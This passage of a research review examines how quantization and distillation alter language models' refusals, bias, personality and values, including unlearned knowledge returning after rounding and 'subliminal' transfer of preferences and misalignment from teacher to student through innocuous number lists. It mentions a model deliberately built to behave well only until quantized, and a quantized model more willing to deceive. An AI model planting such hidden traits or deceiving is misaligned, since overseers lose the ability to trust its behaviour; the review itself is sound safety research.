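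The two kinds of switch nearly balance, even though the original has more right answers to lose and there are more ways to be wrong than right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains that models tend to be less sure when they are wrong, so a small disturbance changes a larger share of their wrong answers. In the example, 20% of the wrong answers change, compared with 4% of the right ones. A wrong answer that changes is also slightly more likely than chance to land on the right option.

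Published measurements show that such switches are common:

| Decision | Precision | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people would prefer | 4 bits | 2.7% | −0.34 points |
| What a photograph shows | 8 bits | 2.4–4.1% | Kept |
| Yes or no to a question about an image | 4 bits | 2.9% | Stable |

The first row comes from *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), which studied reward models. The second comes from *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), and the third from *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026).

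*The Vulnerability Window* also gives a formula for which decisions will change. Suppose a reward model's scores for two answers differ by m, and quantization adds a random error to this difference, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The preference reverses if the error is larger than m and points the other way, which happens with probability

P(reversal) = Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 31% when the difference is half of s, 16% when it equals s, and 2.3% when it is twice s. Across six reward models and five kinds of quantization, between 89% and 100% of the reversals happened where the original difference was less than twice s.

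Confident answers can still change. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) looked at questions on which the original model gave its answer a probability of at least 90%. In the smaller of two models, one 4-bit format changed 11 of 18,125 such answers. At that rate, 0.06%, about 600 in a million confident answers would change. Neither 8-bit version of the larger model changed any of its confident answers.

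Refusals lost and gained through compression also cancel each other out. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 harmful prompts and recorded how often each compressed version stopped refusing a prompt that the original had refused. It also reports the total number of changed outcomes, and subtracting the lost refusals from that total gives the number gained.

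| Model | Lost at 4 bits | Gained at 4 bits | Lost at 20% pruning | Gained at 20% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The overall refusal rate did not fall in Li and colleagues' 4-bit results, although they conclude that compression systematically weakens safety. The six models together lost 34 refusals and gained 46. Mistral's refusal rate stayed the same, even though 18 of its 100 outcomes changed. The lost refusals still matter, because refusing one harmful request doesn't make up for answering another.

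The counts are rough because the detector searched the first 64 tokens for words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". It would have counted a harmful answer that began with a warning as a refusal.

### Bias and toxicity

Scores on two bias tests can move in opposite directions after the same compression. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models with 8 or 14 billion parameters under seven kinds of quantization. The table gives their AWQ results for two of the models.

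| Model | Precision | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Preference for stereotyped sentences | Bias in ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 63.1% | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| | 8 bits | 62.0% | 73.3% | 5.7 |
| | 4 bits | 64.8% | 72.9% | 7.0 |
| | 3 bits | 42.6% | 66.7% | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Original | 79.7% | 74.8% | 2.2 |
| | 8 bits | 79.9% | 74.3% | 2.2 |
| | 4 bits | 78.7% | 75.1% | 1.6 |
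| | 3 bits | 74.6% | 73.3% | 2.2 |

The preference score comes from pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. It is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, so 50% means no preference. The last column comes from questions that don't give enough information to answer them, and zero means the model's answers don't lean towards stereotypes.

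At 3 bits, Llama appears less biased on the sentence pairs and more biased on the questions. The apparent improvement may reflect lost ability, because a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score 50%. The 4-bit result is better evidence of a change in bias, because Llama's bias on ambiguous questions nearly doubled while its knowledge score did not fall. This increase isn't inevitable, since Qwen's bias hardly changed even at 3 bits.

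Quantization also tended to make the models' writing less toxic and shifted its tone slightly from positive towards neutral. The compressed models gave fewer useful answers and left more questions unanswered, so lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean they had become more considerate.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found that most effects were similar across demographic groups, except for fairness when the models wrote out their decisions. Hua and colleagues had found larger differences between groups in smaller models. The findings don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and measured bias differently, but neither study supports using one overall bias score for every group.

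### Personality and politics

Models' answers to personality questionnaires change little when the models are quantized to 4 bits. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, a 60-item questionnaire based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types with four-letter names. The models rated how well each statement described them on a seven-point scale.

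Nine of the twelve 4-bit versions, two per model, received the same personality type as the original model. So did four of the six 2-bit versions. The only letter that changed was the one for making decisions by logic or by feeling. Most versions were ENFJ, a type associated with warmth and giving guidance, perhaps because developers train chat models to behave like helpful assistants.

This test is coarse because a model can keep its type even if many of its 60 answers change. Fu and colleagues also instructed the models to adopt each of the 16 types in turn. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

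| Version | Same type as the original under the same instruction | Type matched the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | – | 7 of 16 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 13 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2 bits | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The 2-bit version was modestly less consistent than the 4-bit version with both the original model and its instructions, but Fu and colleagues report that 2-bit models in general often failed to adopt the requested personality. In the largest models, by contrast, the originals stayed ENFJ whatever the instruction, while the quantized versions changed type more readily. A model with a stable default personality may therefore still change it when instructed.

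These answers come from a questionnaire and may not predict what a model does in a long conversation or an unsupervised task. Fu and colleagues warn against treating the types as fixed traits, since prompts and the method of choosing the next token can also change them.

The evidence on political views is even more limited. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studied a 62-question survey that scores a model's economic and social views separately. The study used mainly 4-bit models, then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.2 1B with and without quantization. In both versions, settings such as the randomness of the output had little effect on the scores, while fine-tuning shifted them significantly. This shows that the two versions respond to similar influences, but not that they hold the same views.

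Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text changed the scores about as often as fine-tuning on political text. So even a clear shift in a model's score after quantization wouldn't necessarily mean that its political values had changed.

### The geometry of emotion concepts

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how two models represent emotions at 16 and 8 bits. Each model wrote 50 short stories about each of 20 emotions. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the activations from a middle layer and subtracted the average for neutral stories to get a direction.

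How the directions relate to one another matters more here than the absolute directions. The direction for "afraid" might be close to the one for "anxious" and far from the one for "blissful". Twenty emotions form 190 pairs, and Jeong ranked the pairs by how similar their directions are. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs have the same order in the 8-bit model as in the 16-bit model, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

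The correlation was only 0.215 for Mistral 7B and 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that 8-bit storage substantially rearranges a model's emotion concepts, even though it usually has little effect on average test scores.

There are good reasons for caution. Jeong presents the comparison as a pilot and warns that two models cannot show how the effect depends on a model's size, its family, the kind of quantization or the layer. The measurement is also very sensitive to its details. Changing eight of them together, including the number of stories and the layer, gave correlations of 0.019 and 0.033. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this second comparison also involved a change in precision.)

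The models' own writing may account for part of the difference. A rounding error can change one word early in a story and lead to a different story from there, so the activations at the midpoint may come from different texts. When Jeong used fixed passages instead, models from five different families had correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with each other. It would be surprising if an 8-bit copy of Mistral resembled its original less than it resembled a Llama model. Running fixed passages through the 8-bit models would be a simple check.

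### Unlearned knowledge that returns

Machine unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as copyrighted books or private data, but quantization can undo this. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that remove chosen knowledge while preserving a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after quantization to 4 bits. Quantization to 8 bits had much less effect.

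They explain that unlearning moves each weight only slightly, because larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. Suppose that 4-bit rounding allows values spaced 0.02 apart, and that unlearning changes a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0314. Both numbers round to 0.04, so the change disappears. A shift of 0.0002 crosses a midpoint between two permitted values for only about 1% of weights, so about 99% round to the same values they would have had without unlearning.

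This explanation seems incomplete, because each weight that crosses a midpoint jumps by 0.02, a hundred times the intended shift. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 weights and unlearning raises each by 0.0002, so the output rises by 2. After rounding, about 100 weights jump by 0.02, and the output still rises by about 2, give or take 0.2. If unlearning had moved only 50 weights, there would be a 60% chance that none crossed a midpoint and the whole change was lost. Rounding can erase a change confined to a few weights, but a change spread consistently over many weights should partly survive. The knowledge may also return because rounding errors, which are much larger than the shifts in individual weights, disrupt a delicate suppression of it.

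Quantization could undo safety training in the same way if that training moves the weights only slightly. A 4-bit model would then behave more like it did before safety training, but keep most of its general abilities. Kadadekar's results for Llama 3.2 1B look somewhat like this. But other formats at about 4 bits hardly affected refusal, even though the gaps between their permitted values are also large compared with a very small change in the weights. The loss of small weight changes through rounding is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

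A direct test would be to quantize versions of a model from just before and just after safety training, then compare their refusals. If rounding erases safety training, the two quantized models should behave almost alike. If the gap between them is as large as it was before quantization, the lost refusals must have another cause. Someone could also deliberately release a model that behaves well only until users quantize it.

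Quantization-aware training should reduce this particular risk when developers use it throughout safety training, as Moonshot reports doing for Kimi K3. This lets small updates add up in the high-precision copy until a weight moves to its next permitted value. Yet *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that quantization-aware training tends to harm safety. Timing and data may explain the difference. Quantization-aware training on ordinary text after safety training is a form of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data is harmless.

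### Lost values or lost ability?

Damage to a model's abilities can look like damage to its values. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model than the one described above, on 450 harmful requests. Plain 4-bit rounding raised its apparent compliance from 57% to 78%, but 42% of its replies were incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. A reply counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. When asked for an insult, the 4-bit model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating".

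These figures limit how much real harmful compliance can have increased. Only 58% of the 4-bit replies were coherent, so at most 58% of all replies can have been both coherent and compliant. For the original model, that share was between 54% and 57%. The judge must have counted at least 88 incoherent replies as carrying out the request. The 4-bit model may still have become less likely to refuse when it replied coherently, but the 21-point increase doesn't show this.

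The evidence is stronger when performance on a control task stays about the same. Qwen3-4B became more willing to deceive while following explicit instructions almost as well as before, and Llama 3.1 8B became more biased at 4 bits without losing knowledge. But each control covers only some of the abilities its test requires. For example, understanding a morally ambiguous request may be harder than following a clear instruction.

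*Bits or permutations?* (2026) uses a more systematic control. It tested whether quantization makes small models more likely to change their answers when someone lists the options in a different order. For comparison, it took the original model's answers and replaced a share r of them with random choices, picking r so that accuracy matched the quantized model's:

r = (A − a)/(A − 0.25),

where A is the original's accuracy, a is the quantized model's, and 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing among four options. If accuracy falls from 65% to 60%, r is 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%. The quantized models did become more sensitive to the order, but no more than this comparison would predict. What the comparison didn't explain was a preference for options in certain positions, which was large in the model that collapsed at 4 bits.

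A similar control would help with bias tests, because it would show how much change to expect from a model that is merely less accurate. It is less suitable for refusal tests, because a damaged model doesn't refuse or comply at random and may default to one behavior, such as attempting to answer every request.

Dhoka and colleagues partly address this by measuring refusals of both unsafe and harmless prompts. If a pruned model refuses fewer unsafe prompts but as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart. If both rates fall, it may only have become less cautious. Neither pattern shows whether the model still recognises harm. Kadadekar and Dhoka and colleagues didn't ask the compressed models whether a request was harmful, or test whether the models would take a harmful shortcut in a harmless task. Their results therefore show that refusal changed, but not whether the models'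 goals did.

### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree widely about how 4-bit quantization affects refusals in Llama 3.2 1B. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate fell by more than 60 points, whereas the figures from Li and colleagues imply a rise of 11 points. They used different prompts and counted refusals differently, but such a large gap probably also reflects the quantization method. Li and colleagues used the NF4 format, whose 16 values are spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve. Unlike AWQ and GPTQ, NF4 needs no calibration data.

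This fits the earlier argument that calibrated rounding can push its errors into directions that matter only for rare requests. But AWQ slightly reduced harmful compliance in Qwen3-4B, which fits less neatly, and an error in converting Llama 3.2 1B could also explain part of Kadadekar's result. To isolate the effect of calibration, researchers would have to quantize one model repeatedly with the same method and number of bits, varying only the share of harmful requests in the calibration data.

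Even an ordinary change of calibration data can measurably change a compressed model's behavior. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* produced 8-bit image classifiers using two separate random samples of 256 images for calibration. The two versions disagreed about as often as an 8-bit version disagreed with the original. A single compressed copy may therefore not represent its compression method, but few studies of refusal report more than one copy per setting.

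Larger models are often more robust, at least within a family. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 4-bit quantization changed 21 of 100 outcomes for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and only 6 for the 8-billion one. In Kadadekar's, refusals fell about three times as much in the 1-billion-parameter Llama as in the 3-billion one. Size is a poor guide across families. Quantization changed only 5 outcomes for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma but 18 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral.

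Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The largest models that developers now ship in 4 bits have more than a trillion, and some went through quantization-aware training. If robustness keeps improving with size, the worst results for small models overstate the danger to the largest ones. Finding out would require measuring refusal and bias in the shipped versions, since neither size nor a stable benchmark score has reliably predicted how these behaviors change.

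## What does a student model inherit from its teacher?

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, called the transfer data. It does not directly constrain the student's weights or its answers to other inputs. A student can therefore become much less likely to refuse harmful requests after training only on harmless ones. It can also acquire its teacher's preference for a particular animal by training on lists of numbers.

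### What the objective constrains

A typical distillation loss has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss on reference answers) + α × KL(teacher ‖ student)

The reference answers come with the dataset, and α sets the weight on matching the teacher. Both terms of the loss are averages over the transfer data. If the KL term reaches zero, the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher on all of that data.

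If the training data contain recipes and business letters but no harmful requests, a student that refuses to help build a weapon and one that agrees will have the same loss, as long as they treat the recipes and letters identically. The teacher's refusals don't affect the loss, so which student training produces depends on the initial weights and on side effects of training.

Developers can pass on the teacher's behaviour in three ways.

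| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | Teacher | The token the teacher chose |
| Full probabilities | Usually the teacher | The teacher's probability for every possible token |
| The student's own attempts | Student | The teacher's probabilities at that point in the student's text |

On the same text, the first two methods push the student in the same direction on average, because the teacher samples each token in proportion to its probability. But sampling adds noise, so the student needs more text to learn how often the teacher produces a rare token.

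A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Training it on text it generates itself provides feedback on those mistakes, but not on kinds of text it never generates. If the student never double-checks a calculation, for example, the teacher's feedback can't show it how to.

### Losing refusal on harmless data

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues distilled three student models that already refused most harmful requests. Each student learned from a larger model in the same family, using a public set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers presented the instructions either as plain text or in the model's chat template, which adds special markers to show who is speaking. They tested every student in the chat template.

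The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two benchmarks.

| Student | Benchmark | Before distillation | After, plain text | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
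| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The chat template did more damage in every row. It also improved the students' ordinary answers more, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would have preferred it.

In Budathoki and colleagues' results, the combination of teacher and student templates seems to matter more than the student's template alone, to which they mainly attribute the damage. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. A mismatch between the templates might weaken everything the student learns, including the changes that harm refusal.

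The teacher doesn't always cause the increase. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, with no teacher, raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, slightly more than distillation did. The teacher made a clear difference for Llama on HarmBench, where the rate was 22.5% after fine-tuning alone and 39.8% after distillation.

Distillation in the chat template also shifted the direction in the students' activations associated with refusal, and made their internal representations of harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. But in Kadadekar's quantized models, that direction barely shifted even when refusals fell sharply. Distillation may therefore change how a model processes harmful requests more than quantization does.

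### Different losses on different tests

Developers often use distillation to teach a model to reason step by step. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched instruction-tuned models. Under a neutral system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), distillation from a reasoning teacher left the average toxicity score close to the baseline, at 20.28% against 17.72%, but the share of answers that endorsed stereotypes rose from 4.91% to 10.50%.

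Supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning had almost the opposite effect. Toxicity rose to 41.93%, while stereotyping stayed at 4.46%. A developer who checked only one of these measures would have approved one of the two changes by mistake. The distilled models' safety score on a set of adversarial prompts also fell from 80% to 20%.

These comparisons show how a model changed, but not where the change came from. The distilled students might have lost some of their own restraint or copied stereotypes from the teacher. Testing the teacher on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

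### Copying the teacher's errors

A student and teacher may make the same mistake because the question is hard. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) therefore compared distilled students with two kinds of control to measure how much a student copies. One was a model with the same initial weights as the teacher, trained independently on the same data in a different order. The other was distilled from a "teacher" that gave every answer the same probability.

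Across more than 4,000 models for images, sound and text, the second control often achieved the best accuracy. Much of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from discouraging overconfidence, which requires no knowledge from the teacher. Students copied their teachers in some settings. Where they copied substantially, their agreement with the teacher usually rose more on the questions the teacher got wrong than on those it got right, and this gap grew as the teacher's share of the loss increased.

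Part of this imbalance may be a matter of arithmetic. In this hypothetical example, the teacher answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| | Agreement when the teacher is right | Agreement when the teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control | 855 of 900 (95%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Distilled student | 864 of 900 (96%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

The student agrees with its teacher more often than the control does, by 1 point on the teacher's right answers and 12 points on its wrong ones. In both cases, the student has closed exactly a fifth of the gap between the control and full agreement. The control already shared most of the right answers, so there was little left to copy except mistakes. The imbalance therefore doesn't prove that distillation favours errors as such, but the student still ends up with more of its teacher's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues also showed that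 students can reliably copy a specific error planted in the teacher.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

Copied errors at least concern the task that the student is learning. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits with no apparent connection to the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment in the following steps:

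1. They instructed a model to love a particular animal and to think about it all the time. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, collecting 30,000 answers.
3. A filter removed every answer that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and they kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about the animal.
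5. They trained a control student on lists from a copy that had never received the instruction.
6. They asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The original work used the same design for code and for written-out reasoning, and for a misaligned teacher as well as for animal preferences.

In the replication, students of Qwen 2.5 7B often came to favour the teacher's animal. The effect was stronger for politicians. The student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The teachers' lists were hard to distinguish from the control's. For the panda teacher, a simple classifier given one list from each would have identified the teacher's about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

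The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Students of the Qwen teachers that favored elephants, dogs and tigers became less likely to name those animals. Replacing the numbers with chess moves also weakened the effect, while using single digits instead of three-digit numbers strengthened it. The training also did some general damage, since only about half of the Qwen students' answers about animals were valid, down from 99%.

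Harmful dispositions, which are closer to goals than a favourite animal is, can pass from teacher to student in a similar way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers, which made them misaligned, then had them supervise students on benign prompts. The students became misaligned under all three methods of distillation. The effect was weakest when students learned from sampled text, and about equally strong when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities or from supervision of their own attempts. In the last case, the students never trained on text written by the teacher, so filtering that text would not have protected them.

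### The theorem for one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student's first training step can't move it away from its teacher, regardless of the transfer data. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a short derivation.

Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the Jacobian, which measures how much each output on the transfer data changes with each weight.

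1. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd.
2. If the student's loss is half the squared difference in outputs, its gradient is −J′Jd, where J′ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. One step of gradient descent moves the student by ηJ′Jd, where η is the learning rate.
4. The inner product of this step with the teacher's move is η × d′J′Jd, which equals η times the squared length of Jd.

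A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the teacher's move was one small step that lowered some other loss, such as a loss for failing to name owls, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss, even if the transfer data never mentions owls.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output on every number list is a + 0.1b. The weight b controls how much the model likes owls, and a does something else. The teacher has raised b by 1, so its outputs are 0.1 higher. When the student is trained on those outputs, gradient descent changes a ten times as much as b, because a affects the output ten times as much. By the end of training, a has risen by 0.099 and b by 0.0099. The student now matches the teacher exactly on the number lists, but its liking for owls has increased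 only 1% as much as the teacher's.

If we add lists of a second kind, on which the output is a − 0.1b, the teacher's outputs rise on the first kind and fall on the second. A change in a can't produce both effects, so the student must eventually raise b by the full amount. It does so slowly because b has a curvature of only 0.02, compared with 2 for a. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student has acquired 63% of the trait after 100 steps and 99% after 500.

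### A connection with sloppy directions

For squared error, J′J is the Fisher information matrix on the transfer data, and the squared length of Jd measures how stiff the teacher's move d is on that data. The student doesn't move if every part of d has exactly zero effect there, and it moves towards the teacher slowly if d is merely sloppy. A trait can therefore pass to the student only if the change that produced it is not wholly sloppy on the transfer data. Zhang and Chen make this point about directions with exactly zero effect. Extending it to sloppy directions, and to the values of language models, is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

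In one experiment, Zhang and Chen trained small networks to classify both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then taught these teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals. The students learned only from the teachers' digit outputs on images of digits. To predict what the students would inherit, Zhang and Chen calculated how much of the relevant change in the teacher's weights could be reconstructed from those outputs.

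| Network | Share that could be reconstructed | Student's confusion rate, relative to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | About 0 | About 0 |
| Narrow, fully connected | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Simulated quantum | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The ranking fits the theory, although the calculation clearly underestimates the transfer in the second row. Visibility also fell as the fully connected networks got wider. So a trait may be obvious in the teacher and still not pass to the student, because it leaves no trace in the outputs the student copies.

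*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) offers related evidence from language models. It adds a known vector to each teacher's activations, and the student recovers a distorted version of that vector. We would expect some distortion from the theorem, because multiplying d by J′J stretches its stiff components and shrinks its sloppy ones. Using the Fisher matrix to undo this stretching largely restored the original direction.

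### Beyond one step and one starting point

The theorem covers only the first small training step, but real distillation takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens in later steps. Their network had ten outputs for digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to copy only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.28% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

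At each step, they compared the direction that improved the copying with the direction that improved digit recognition. The two were only slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive on 78% of steps, and this was enough to produce the effect. When they removed the shared component at every step where it was positive, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student copied the three extra outputs as well as before.

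In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) use a similar network to explain why noise can teach a student more than real images can. Noise exercises many parts of the network at once, so it exposes more of what the teacher has learned. Developers therefore cannot assume that meaningless transfer data are safe.

If teacher and student start from different weights, the guarantee no longer holds, because the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd. It also reflects every other difference between the two models, so the student's step may move it toward the teacher or away from it. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer can happen but is usually much weaker. Its table for Pythia models with 160 million parameters counts the training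 runs in which a student chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control did.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
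| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

One of the rare exceptions, a run in the last row, gained 61.1 points. Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. Using a teacher from another family therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Competing explanations

The theorem explains why a trait can pass from teacher to student, but not what in a list of numbers carries it. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in many of the animal experiments the teacher only received an instruction.

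Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that an instruction giving the teacher a trait works much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists of numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. The students learned a similar vector of their own, and undoing that change removed more than half of the trait. On this account, transfer between different models is weak because each model represents the same concept differently, so a vector affects each model's numbers differently.

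Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found this pattern only when they had steered the teacher with a vector. Students of instructed teachers acquired the preference without imitating the vector. The results may differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift caused by the instruction, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on an instructed teacher's numbers, and that failed.

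Hadley and Gultepe propose that a trait passes from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights. They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and the number nine, carried the trait.

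Tang and colleagues found that in some models, the frequencies of the numbers alone can transmit much of a teacher's bias. They drew random numbers that matched how often a biased teacher used each one, but ignored the prompt and the order of the list. These lists produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines how weak signals add up. For each list, it measures how much higher the log probability is under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. Averaged over the teacher's own lists, this gap is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. If the gap averaged 0.01 nats per list and followed a bell curve, even an ideal classifier given one biased list and one neutral list would pick out the biased one only about 54% of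 the time. Over 10,000 lists, though, the gaps would add up to about 100 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the biased instruction. This would explain how lists that a classifier can barely tell from neutral ones can still change a student.

Liu and colleagues tracked how far students drifted in the direction of the trait. A single list's gap barely predicted the effect of training on that list, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they grouped lists by gap size, the correlation with drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Penalising this drift during training reduced malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The intervention supports their account, but it requires knowing which trait to look for.

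These explanations are largely compatible. Accidental connections may determine which numbers a trait makes more likely, and the resulting small preferences may add up to something like a steering vector. The findings on training methods conflict more sharply. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs both an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and low-rank training, which restricts the update to a few directions. Tang and colleagues produced it without either. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is typically absent when training can change all the weights freely, and that restricting the update or adding more data strengthens it. Low-rank training is popular because it takes less compute, and it might have been expected to limit side effects rather than strengthen them.

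### The concept or the attitude?

Students may inherit their teacher's focus on a subject more readily than its values. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher told to love cats and others on numbers from a teacher told to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model.

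Students did inherit the teacher's attitude for another trait. When the teacher loved the colour crimson, its students named crimson as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with only 3% when the teacher hated it.

Even the concept a student inherits can be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probabilities of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more, in relative terms, than that of the teacher's own trait. Training on data from a teacher told to love emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Favourite colours and animals are therefore poor evidence that a student has inherited a goal. Askin and colleagues' misaligned students are better evidence, because they gave harmful advice in response to ordinary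 requests.

### Reporting what distillation changes

A student can lose a value if no example in the transfer data involves it, and it can also gain a trait that is not mentioned in the data. Both are possible because many behaviours share the same weights. Training on recipes changes weights that also affect refusal, and if the data contain no harmful requests, nothing corrects the damage. Similarly, a change that made the teacher malicious can also affect its answers to harmless questions, and the student may reproduce that change by learning to match those answers.

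Wang proposes that anyone who publishes a distilled model include a Distillation Loss Statement. In it, the publisher would describe the model's intended use and main performance measure, list the other abilities the student was supposed to keep, and identify the tests used to check them. The publisher would also list the losses found and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable. For the assistant that manages disk space, a developer might promise that the student protects backups even when this takes an extra hour, and report how often it did so on machines unlike those in the transfer data.

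This would make it easier to notice when a report gave only a benchmark score and left out the other abilities. Wang accepts that some of a teacher's behaviours ought to disappear in distillation. The main difficulty is measurement, especially when outsiders can't inspect the teacher. The statement could also leave out abilities the developer didn't think of.

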